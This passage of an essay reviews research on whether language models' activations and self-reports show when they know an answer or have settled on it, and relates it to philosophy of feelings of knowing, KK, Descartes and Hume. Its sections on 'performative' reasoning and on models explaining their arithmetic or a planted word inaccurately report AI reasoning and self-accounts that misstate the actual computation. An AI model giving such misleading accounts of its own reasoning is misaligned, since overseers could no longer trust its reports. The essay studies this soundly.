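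The sceptical interpretation is that the probes mostly detect how hard the question is, or what it is about. Without examining a model, anyone can guess that it is more likely to know Einstein's birth year than a minor wrestler's. In one of the models, the correct answers with the highest probe scores were the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. Activations may represent fame in a way that carries over well from trivia to birth years, which would explain why the probes did better on new questions.

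Probes trained separately on the narrower sets of questions also mostly relied on directions in the activations that were unrelated to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some of these probes probably learned cues specific to one set. If the model had a single signal for "I can answer this", probes trained on different sets should have found roughly the same direction.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the sceptical case more generally. It introduces a way to estimate how much of a prediction could come from the question alone, and finds that many standard tests contain strong clues in their questions. When it controls for these clues, the model's own awareness does contribute, but much less than earlier studies reported. Clues in the question can still be useful to anyone who only wants to know whether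 to trust the next answer.

Mathematics problems whose difficulty for people is known allow a more direct comparison of the two interpretations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on how secondary school students had done. They trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict how often the model would succeed. The probes' predictions correlated with the students' difficulty scores at 0.83 to 0.87, but with the model's success rate at only 0.40 to 0.64.

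So the activations contain clearer information about what students find hard than about what a model will get right. Much of this information was available from the wording of the problems, since a predictor that used only the words reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the students' difficulty scores and 0.25 to 0.47 with the models' success rates.

However, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so the signal isn't just difficulty for humans. It might still be difficulty for language models in general, since models probably share many strengths and weaknesses that students don't have.

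A better test would use questions that one model can answer and another can't, or test a single model before and after it learns the answer. The experiments by Fu and colleagues come close to the second design, and the models' untrained judgements mostly failed to improve as their knowledge did. This favours the sceptical interpretation for what models report when asked, though a probe might find information missing from those reports. The activations clearly contain model-specific information, but a predictor needs little of it to reach an AUROC of 0.75 on questions that vary widely in difficulty.

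Predictions from the question alone also became less accurate when the model reasoned more before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of simple probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information may have been present in a form that simple probes can't detect.

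On the competition problems, the correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and flexible probes did even worse. Some of the fall could be noise, because Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS only five times on each problem, compared with 50 for the smaller models. But we would also expect a fall if success depends on steps that the model has not yet taken. The activations at the end of the question can show that a problem looks hard, but they can't contain the result of a calculation that the model will only carry out over the next thousand tokens.

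## Language models: signals during reasoning and after the answer

As a model writes out its working, each result becomes part of the text it reads next, so a judgement halfway through a solution can draw on results that did not exist when the question ended. Researchers can also stop a model at any point, ask it a question or read its activations, and then let it continue unaffected by the interruption. Metcalfe's students rated their warmth every 15 seconds, and the ratings may have distracted them.

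### Asking again along the way

Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then gave it longer and longer parts of each solution and asked each time, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" The score was again the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The scores became more extreme as the model processed more of its solution. The average score rose towards 1 when the model's final response was "yes" and fell towards 0 when it was "no". The AUROC also rose, but it measures how well a score predicts the model's own final response, not whether the solution is right. It should end up at or near 1 however well or badly the model judges its solutions, because the last score largely determines the final response.

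An invented example with four problems shows how far certainty and accuracy can come apart:

| Problem | Solution | Early score | Last score | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.6 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | Right | 0.4 | 0.05 | No |
| D | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.05 | No |

The early scores don't predict the final response (AUROC 0.5), while the last scores predict it perfectly (AUROC 1). But half of the "yes" responses and half of the "no" responses go with right solutions, and the AUROC for correctness is 0.5 at both points. The model has become far more certain but no better at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones.

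Fu and colleagues did measure correctness in a separate test, using a model they had trained to judge its own knowledge and 440 MATH problems:

| Part of the solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Average score for right solutions minus wrong ones | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

This model's judgements became more accurate, but halfway through they were only a little better than those made from the question alone. The largest gain came in the last quarter, when the model was presumably arriving at its answer, so a judgement made then reflects confidence in an answer.

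### Probes on intermediate answers

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length, often reach an answer, check it and then try another method, so their reasoning can contain several answers to the same question. Each answer is the output of a finished attempt and an intermediate result of the whole process.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's activations show which of the answers it reaches while reasoning are correct. They used six open reasoning models and cut each model's reasoning into chunks at expressions such as "wait" and "double-check". Another model picked out the answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the chunk.

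In the most closely studied model, which has 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were also fairly well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on. The average gap between their predicted probability and the actual success rate ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points across all the models. The gap was much larger on unfamiliar problems. A probe trained on MATH was off by 28 points on problems from AIME, a harder competition, although it still ranked the answers reasonably well (AUROC 0.76).

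Some information about an answer's correctness was present before the model had written the answer. The probe's predictions were right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through, and 79% at the end. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers to MATH problems were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC is more informative here because always predicting "correct" would score no better than chance.

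Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information, because they go on reasoning after the probe rates an answer as very likely correct. But the models may be unable to use it. The probe learned from thousands of marked answers which patterns accompany correct ones, and the rest of the model may not respond to those patterns. The probe might also detect something simpler, such as the same answer coming up for the third time. Repetition would be a good reason for confidence, but detecting it isn't quite the same as recognising that an answer is correct.

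### Settled before the writing stops

A model's answer may be settled long before the model stops writing. Three studies from 2026 looked for the moment this happens, and each defined that moment differently.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) count an answer as settled when it can be read from the model's activations. They trained probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and asked a second model to guess the answer from the written reasoning alone.

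The results depended on the questions. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probes could usually predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from the start. The second model, which read the text, could do so only later. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved gradually along with the text.

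Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing that the model is already confident. But some changes of direction in the text seem genuine. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses, and these contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the others. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the time the model noticed that the question specified Python 3.

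As with the job offers, a choice can be predictable before it is made, so the probes' success doesn't show that the model had already decided. The forced answers are better evidence, because they show that the model could already produce the same answer without the rest of its reasoning.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied intermediate answers, used a stricter definition in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. They gave Qwen3-4B short tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to give its verdict last. At each token, they calculated how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no". They counted the model as settled once its eventual answer was at least 7.4 times as likely as the alternative, a probability of about 88%, provided it then stayed at least as likely as the alternative until the verdict appeared.

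By this definition, the model settled 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict became readable, which happened about 37 to 54 tokens into the response. In a task where it compared two sums and was right 84% of the time, it settled on a wrong answer in eight cases, about 19 tokens early on average.

Because this definition requires that the preference never reverses, it can only be applied in retrospect. When the model settles, there is no way to rule out a later reversal, from inside or outside the model. A completion flag has to be readable when the process finishes, but a strong preference at that moment only predicts that the process has finished.

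The third definition, from Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, places commitment at the sentence where the probability of the model's answer rises most. To find that sentence, they cut the reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability of that answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model usually committed in one jump. On average the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the questions. In Google's Gemma 4, it came only 13% to 23% of the way through.

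Before the jump, some models assigned other answers a high probability, 69% on average, and then dropped them. Reasoning that contained these temporary answers was more than twice as long. So a model's confident answer partway through its reasoning is not always its final answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later reasoning matters by altering numbers in the reasoning before or after the jump. GPT-OSS still gave its original answer in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of those before it. When they altered half the numbers, it gave its original answer in 72% of runs for changes after the jump and 27% for changes before it.

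This comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model still had all of its earlier reasoning, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after them, so the model had no later reasoning in which to detect the mistake. Altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later text has little or no effect. The study also left out problems that the models could solve without reasoning, where an answer would presumably have been available at once.

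Decisions about what to do can also form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a simple probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the model's activations along the direction the probe found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

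Much of the later writing is checking. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), about 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirm what the model has already written. But a recheck that finds nothing wrong can still be worthwhile, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will find an error. If the model chooses an answer and then checks it, the choosing may well have finished when the checking begins. The answer would then be settled, but the model would have less reason to be confident in it than after a proper check.

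### What stopping early saves and costs

If a signal reliably shows that an answer has settled, a model can stop reasoning at that point and lose little. Three of the studies tested this with probes:

| Study | Questions | Reasoning saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | MATH | 19% | 88.6% correct, the same as with full reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | MATH | 24% | 88.2% correct |
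| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU | 68% | 97% of full accuracy |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA | 50% | 97% of full accuracy |
| Scalena and colleagues | MATH | 26% | 98% of full accuracy |
| Scalena and colleagues | MATH | 39% | 89% of full accuracy |
| Scalena and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 6% | 86% correct, down from 97% |

(The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, at "similar accuracy".)

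The probes picked up information about each particular problem. When Zhang and colleagues instead stopped the model after a fixed number of intermediate answers, using about as many tokens, it got about 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% with the probe. Still, every probe sometimes stopped the model too early. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when a sixteenth of the reasoning was cut, so some of the text that looked unnecessary was evidently still helping the model reach the right answer.

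The probes also detect different things. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to detect a correct answer, so the model stops when it is probably right. The other two detect an answer that the model will go on to give, so stopping there keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A person who stops thinking when an answer feels right relies on something closer to the first kind of signal, but has not had thousands of earlier answers marked as right or wrong.

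### After the answer

Once the answer is complete, a model can assess it as a whole. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal at the first token after the answer, which was a line break in their set-up. A model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break could reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer.

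Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. A probe on the activations at the line break right after the original answer predicted the model's verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. So the model had largely assessed its answer before the researchers asked it to.

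That figure is about the model's verdict, which was often wrong. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its incorrect ones. These percentages imply that an answer the model accepted had about an 82% chance of being right, hardly better than the 75.5% for all its answers. A rejection was much more informative, because only about 16% of rejected answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as the kind of separate assessment that Fleming and Daw proposed for people. They argue that the probabilities that produced an answer could never reveal an error in it, because those probabilities favoured it. This claim is too strong for open questions. If the most probable of 20 answers has a probability of 15%, the same probabilities imply that it is probably wrong.

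Their measurements are better evidence for a separate assessment than this argument is. Among the model's wrong answers, the confidence it had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but the probability of the answer's tokens did not (AUROC 0.48). Some assessment of the answer must therefore use information that these probabilities leave out.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the signal. They replaced the answer with meaningless average values, which nearly eliminated the model's ability to detect its errors (d-prime fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring the original activations at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the signal at the line break alone made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

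The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered again. Of the wrong answers that it changed, it corrected about a third. Its stated confidence barely predicted which ones it would correct (AUROC 0.52), and the probe was a little better (0.61). Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. An AUROC of 0.61 is weak support for that, although the probe reached 0.77 in a Qwen model and between 0.81 and 0.86 when Gemma checked wrong answers that the researchers had supplied.

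### Confidence before and after solving

If solving a problem provides useful evidence, a model should judge its chances better afterwards. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be correct. There were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. In the table, calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the actual success rate, in percentage points:

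| Model and questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 38 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 48 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 34 | 47 |

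The AUROC rose in five of the six comparisons, but only Claude's improvement in mathematics was clearly larger than the margin of error. Claude's judgements before it started did not predict which mathematics problems it would get right, but its judgements afterwards predicted this quite well. For trivia, where there is little to work out, the two judgements were about equally good.

Claude's judgements of the logic puzzles became worse after it answered them, with a calibration error of 47 points. Perhaps reading its own arguments made the model more confident in wrong answers. Kale also found that models stayed confident after making up an answer. So producing an answer can make a model more confident without giving it better evidence.

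Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, barely changed the pattern. Both judgements became much less reliable on 201 new questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. As with the delivery company's route planner, how reliable a model's confidence is seems to depend on whether the new questions are like the old ones.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) repeats the comparison with nine sets of questions and adds five open models, whose activations a probe can read. Stated confidence was again usually better after answering than before, though the improvements were modest. Probes did better than stated confidence at both points. Before the open models answered, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence by 0.11 for factual questions, 0.09 for logic and 0.05 for mathematics. One would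 expect the small advantage in mathematics if the missing information did not exist yet, rather than being present but unreported.

Kale also trained a predictor that used activations from before the answer to estimate a probe's confidence after it. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration. Some of the later confidence is evidently predictable before the answer, but the predictor had learned from many completed answers of a similar kind.

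### Does a model's account describe what it did?

The signals discussed so far concern whether an answer is settled or right. A model can also describe how it reached an answer, and researchers can sometimes compare this description with the computation itself.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum. Another worked out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

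The model's sum was right, and its explanation described a correct method, but not the one it had used. It probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add separately, by practising on sums during training. A model could similarly report "I've worked it out" because people usually say so at that point, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to finishing.

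Despite this example, models may still be able to detect some of their own internal states. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 and reported the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added the pattern of activations for "bread" to the model's activations before the planted word. The model was now more likely to accept the word as its own, and could give a reason for choosing it.

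The text was identical in both cases, so the different replies must have come from the altered internal state. To judge whether it meant a word, the model apparently checks the word against what it was representing beforehand. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than an accurate explanation would be, since that might have come from general knowledge.

But the model's report was also false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model detected a state that normally accompanies choosing a word and reported that it had chosen this one. A report that depends on a leftover completion flag would be wrong in the same way.

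### The dispute over privileged access

People can usually tell whether they are hungry without watching how much they eat. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning that a person can know their own mental states in a way that others can't. A language model would have the equivalent if it had information about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from its behaviour.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues proposed a test of whether a model has information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had such information.

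Song and colleagues object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that a model might predict itself best simply because no other model is as close to it in training and tendencies. Someone might likewise predict their twin's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to the twin's mind. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to the other models.

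Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. On this view, the advantage doesn't require a model to monitor its own processing. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the two results, although "access" then means little more than that a model uses its own concepts whenever it thinks.

A related dispute concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues then showed that the model was judging the style of the sentence. When they asked it for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes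 that models were also no better at estimating their own temperature than at estimating other models' temperatures.

Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard. A model has privileged access only if its report is more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same computation or less. This excludes cases where a model reads its own text and draws a conclusion any reader could draw.

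Newer tests have not settled the matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what that model will do in related cases. When the researchers replaced the explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the predictions got worse, even if the other model was more capable. However, they took replacements only from other model families. A closely related model might have given equally useful explanations, so Song's objection about similarity is hard to rule out.

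*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test more like Binder's. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Training helped considerably, but each model predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement seems to have come entirely from the training examples.

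*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) goes further by comparing models with a simple probe that read only the numerical codes for the input words, before any layer of the model had processed them. The probe did as well as the models on the paper's self-report tests, so a model should not need access to its own computation to do well on them.

Predictions of success from the question alone raised the same difficulty, because an accurate report may come from the model's internal state or from public clues that lead to the same conclusion. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that introspection is therefore hard to establish from accuracy alone, and that researchers need evidence that the report and the behaviour have the same internal cause.

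The planted-word experiment comes closest to providing such evidence, because Lindsey changed the internal state without changing the text. The experiment that restored Gemma's activations after its answer used a similar logic. Both show that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but the reports were unreliable in both. Claude described the planted word as its own choice, and Gemma accepted two-thirds of its wrong answers.

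## What a system may conclude from its own sense of knowing

A feeling of knowing that is sometimes wrong can still be useful evidence to anyone who knows roughly how unreliable it is, just as a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is still worth having. This applies to the feeling in a person and to its functional form in a machine.

Suppose the feeling occurs in 90% of cases where someone knows the answer and in 20% of cases where they don't. These figures are invented, but they give a d-prime of about 2.1, close to what people achieved in the arithmetic experiments. The chance that someone with the feeling knows the answer also depends on what share of the answers they know overall. Schunn and colleagues provide two possible base rates, 25.9% and 9.6%.

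At the higher rate, the person knows 259 out of 1,000 answers and has the feeling for 233 of them. They also have it for 148 of the 741 answers they don't know. So they have the feeling 381 times and know the answer in 233 of those cases, or 61%.

| Share of answers the person knows | Chance of knowing, with the feeling | Chance of knowing, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% | 61% | 4% |
| 9.6% | 32% | 1% |

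At the lower rate, the feeling more than triples the chance that the person knows the answer, but they still probably don't know it.

Odds make this calculation quicker. The feeling is 4.5 times as common when the person knows the answer (90% / 20%), so having it multiplies the odds of knowing by 4.5. Not having it is eight times as common when they don't know (80% / 10%), so its absence divides the odds by eight. In this example, the feeling's absence is stronger evidence than its presence.

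The figure of 4.5 depends on the questions. With deceptive questions, the feeling may be about as common when people don't know the answer as when they do, in which case it should not change their estimate. Someone who doesn't notice that a question is deceptive will still multiply by 4.5.

People can also count the same evidence twice. If the feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the topic, someone might have the feeling and then add, "and I've read a lot about this, so I probably do know". Multiplying the odds by 4.5 twice would raise their estimate from 26% to 88%, when the evidence supports only 61%.

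This calculation is about whether the person knows the answer, not whether retrieval has finished. If the feeling comes from recognising the question, it might occur with, say, 90% of finished retrievals and 75% of unfinished ones. The feeling would then raise the chance that retrieval had finished from 50% to only 55%, even if it were good evidence that the person knew the answer.

### Can a feeling justify a belief?

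Hardly anyone has measured how often their feelings of knowing are right, but people rely on them all day, and this usually seems reasonable. Philosophers therefore ask whether such a feeling can justify a belief by itself, without a calculation like the one above.

Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *The nature of epistemic feelings*, describes the feeling of knowing as having two parts, a positive quality and the thing the person is trying to remember but isn't yet aware of. The feeling also prompts the person to search their memory, while a feeling of error prompts them to check. Arango-Muñoz takes the idea that these feelings prompt action from the philosopher Joëlle Proust, who compares them to affordances, the possibilities for action that people perceive in things around them. Young children and animals can apparently respond to feelings of certainty and uncertainty without having any concept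 of knowledge.

If the feeling mainly guides action, weaker evidence is enough to justify relying on it. Someone with a 32% chance of knowing the answer would be wrong to believe that they know it, but searching for two seconds could still be worthwhile.

On Jérôme Dokic's account, people have to learn what these feelings mean. The feelings come from processes that monitor things like how easily a thought comes, and Dokic suggests that many of these feelings "seem to be recruited by the organism through some form of learning". *Metacognitive Feelings* applies this to faces. A face feels familiar when it is surprisingly easy to process, given how hard it is to identify. People learn that this feeling usually goes with faces they have seen before, but the feeling doesn't go away when they know for certain that the face is new to them.

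On this view, the feeling can justify a belief only if the system has learned correctly what the feeling indicates and the link between the two has not changed. Fu and colleagues' language models failed to meet a similar condition when new training changed what they knew but not their judgement of their own knowledge.

A person's beliefs can also affect the feeling. Arango-Muñoz describes a study in which people learned 60 pairs of words and predicted how many they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. Their predictions hardly depended on the delay unless they compared several delays or the question mentioned forgetting. Arango-Muñoz concludes that some feelings depend on the concepts a person has in mind. If so, a feeling may partly reflect what someone already believed about their memory, and treating it as new evidence would count that belief twice. But the people in this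 study could have worked out their predictions from general beliefs about memory, without consulting a feeling.

Shea gives feelings a larger role in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, starting from the difference between drawing a conclusion and merely having one thought after another. In an example from Paul Boghossian, a highly strung person thinks "I'm having so much fun" and then always thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to follow from it. Conversely, a student can understand every line of a valid proof and still not see why one line follows from the line before.

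Shea suggests that the student lacks a feeling that the step is reliable. If the student instead lacked a belief that the line follows, that belief would be another premise, and the student would then need to see that the line follows from the longer list, and so on forever. A feeling isn't a premise, so it doesn't start this regress. Shea argues that the feeling is part of why a thinker is entitled to a conclusion, since it helps them tell good steps from bad ones without examining each one.

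People can also have this feeling about invalid steps, as Shea accepts. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" feels right to many people, although the street could be wet because someone washed it. The feeling can therefore contribute to entitlement only if it tends to accompany good reasoning. A critic could then say that the reliability of the reasoning alone provides the entitlement. Shea answers that a feeling of uncertainty makes people stop and look for more information, so the feeling helps to make their reasoning reliable. This is plausible, but Shea's evidence comes mostly from perception, memory and action, and extending it to inference is a proposal.

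### Knowing that one knows

Many philosophers have held that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, a thesis called KK. People who feel sure of an answer they don't have are not counterexamples, because KK applies only to people who know. The person who thinks of "Canberra" and dismisses it as a stray association is a more plausible counterexample, although one could deny that they know the answer.

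Timothy Williamson's argument against KK is about a short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree. *Luminosity Everywhere* makes the tree 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres. Suppose that Magoo's eyesight is never accurate to the inch, that he knows this, and that he knows whatever he correctly deduces from things he knows. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 6 inches tall.
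2. He also knows that if it were 7 inches tall, he would not know that it wasn't 6.
3. According to KK, he knows that he knows that it is not 6 inches tall.
4. From steps 2 and 3 he can deduce that it is not 7 inches tall, so he knows this too.
5. The same reasoning takes him from 7 to 8, from 8 to 9, and so on. After 660 rounds, he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.
6. But it *is* 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

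Williamson concludes that KK is false. To know something, a person needs a margin for error, and to know that they know it, they need a wider one. Suppose that Magoo can rule out a height only if it is at least 100 inches from the true one. He then knows that the tree is not 560 inches tall, because that is 106 inches too short. But as far as he knows, the tree might be 650 inches. If it were, 560 would be only 90 inches off, and he could not rule it out. So he doesn't know that he knows the tree is not 560 inches tall.

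*Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008), one of the main replies, argues that the key premise is ambiguous between knowing by looking and knowing in any way. Magoo's poor eyesight limits what he can know by looking. He can see that the tree is not 6 inches tall, but he learns that it is not 7 by combining what he sees with what he knows about his eyesight. To rule out 8 inches, he would need to know that if the tree were 8 inches tall, he would not know *in any way* that it wasn't 7. Facts about his eyesight alone don't establish this, so the argument can't go past 7 inches.

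A defender of Williamson could answer that deduction doesn't improve Magoo's eyesight. Everything he concludes about the tree still depends on one blurry look, so it should still need a margin. *Luminosity Everywhere* suggests a different solution, which is to reject the margin. If knowledge has sharp boundaries, there must be some height that Magoo can rule out even though he can't rule out the next inch up.

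The dispute over KK matters little for the feeling of knowing. If KK is true, people might still discover that they know something only by thinking about it, with no feeling beforehand. If KK is false, they could still be right about their own knowledge nearly all the time, because the argument against KK mainly affects borderline cases, such as a name that someone can only just remember. Any monitor with limited precision would be unreliable in those cases too.

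### Proofs one no longer has in view

Someone who worked out 23 × 27 yesterday may remember the answer, 621, but none of the steps. The computation has finished, but the person now has only its output and a memory of having done it.

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes says that while he attends to the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, he can't help believing it. Once he turns to something else, he can remember seeing clearly that it was true and still wonder whether he is naturally prone to error even about what seems most obvious. To resolve this doubt, he set out to prove that God exists and is not a deceiver, so that he could trust what he had once clearly understood.

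Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's argument was circular, because Descartes had to trust his clear understanding to prove that God exists. Descartes answered that he needed God's guarantee only for proofs he remembered, not for those he was attending to. But the proof of God's existence also becomes a memory as soon as he thinks about something else, and then it needs the same guarantee.

Earlier, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes had suggested a more practical remedy, which was to go through a chain of reasoning repeatedly, faster each time, until one seems to grasp it all at once and hardly relies on memory. This might work for a short proof. But Descartes didn't consider that answers that come quickly tend to feel right, so rehearsing a flawed proof could make it feel more certain without correcting the flaw.

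A remembered result can be wrong because the calculation was wrong or because the memory is. If someone gets such products right 95% of the time and remembers them correctly 98% of the time, they should be about 93% sure of 621, which is good enough for most purposes. If people refused to trust any step they weren't currently looking at, they also couldn't work through most proofs, because nobody can attend to line 1 and line 40 at the same time.

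David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that keeping every step in view would not give certainty. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. Mathematicians become more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, more confident still when their friends approve, and most confident when scholars in general accept it. Hume concluded that knowledge of a proof is only probable.

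Suppose a proof has 100 steps and its author gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that the whole proof is right is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The author then checks it and finds nothing wrong. If this check catches nine out of ten faulty proofs and never flags a correct one, the chance rises to 99%. If the author tends to overlook the same mistake twice and so catches only three out of ten, it rises to 93%. A different method makes a better check. For example, 23 × 27 can be checked as (25 − 2) × (25 + 2), which is 625 − 4, or 621.

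Hume then applied the argument to the estimate itself. The estimate that the proof is 90% likely to be right also comes from a fallible mind, so we should allow for mistakes in it, then for mistakes in that correction, and so on without end. Hume thought that each new doubt weakens the belief a little, so that if we followed the argument consistently, no belief would be left. He didn't think anyone could do this, because we form judgements as involuntarily as we breathe, and after a few steps the reasoning becomes too strained to affect us.

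This regress has two problems. First, infinitely many reductions don't have to add up to a total loss. If the first doubt leaves 90% of a belief, the second leaves 99% of what remains, the third 99.9%, and so on, the belief never falls below 89%. Second, doubt about an estimate doesn't have to lower it. If the estimate is 90% and the true figure is as likely to be 95% as 85%, the average is still 90%. Hume assumed that every correction goes downwards, but someone who examines their own record may find that they have been underconfident.

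Neither reply affects his first step. A theorem can be certain while a person's belief that they have proved it is only very probable, however certain they feel.

### The pilot short of oxygen

Hume's doubts apply to everyone all the time, but a person may also have a particular reason to distrust their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, and the readings make her conclusion 99% likely. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. At this altitude, pilots who do such calculations reach the right conclusion only half the time.

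Aisha feels sure, but a pilot who had got the calculation wrong would feel just as sure. The feeling is equally common whether the calculation is right or wrong, so it should not change the odds she gives to being right.

Many philosophers think she should become much less confident. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) is a standard defence of this view. Her new evidence is about her and not about the fuel, so someone on the ground with the same readings has no reason to doubt the result. To decide whether to trust her calculation, she has to set it aside. Otherwise she could argue that she concluded there was enough fuel, that there *is* enough, and that her mind must therefore be working well, but a pilot with the wrong answer could argue the same way.

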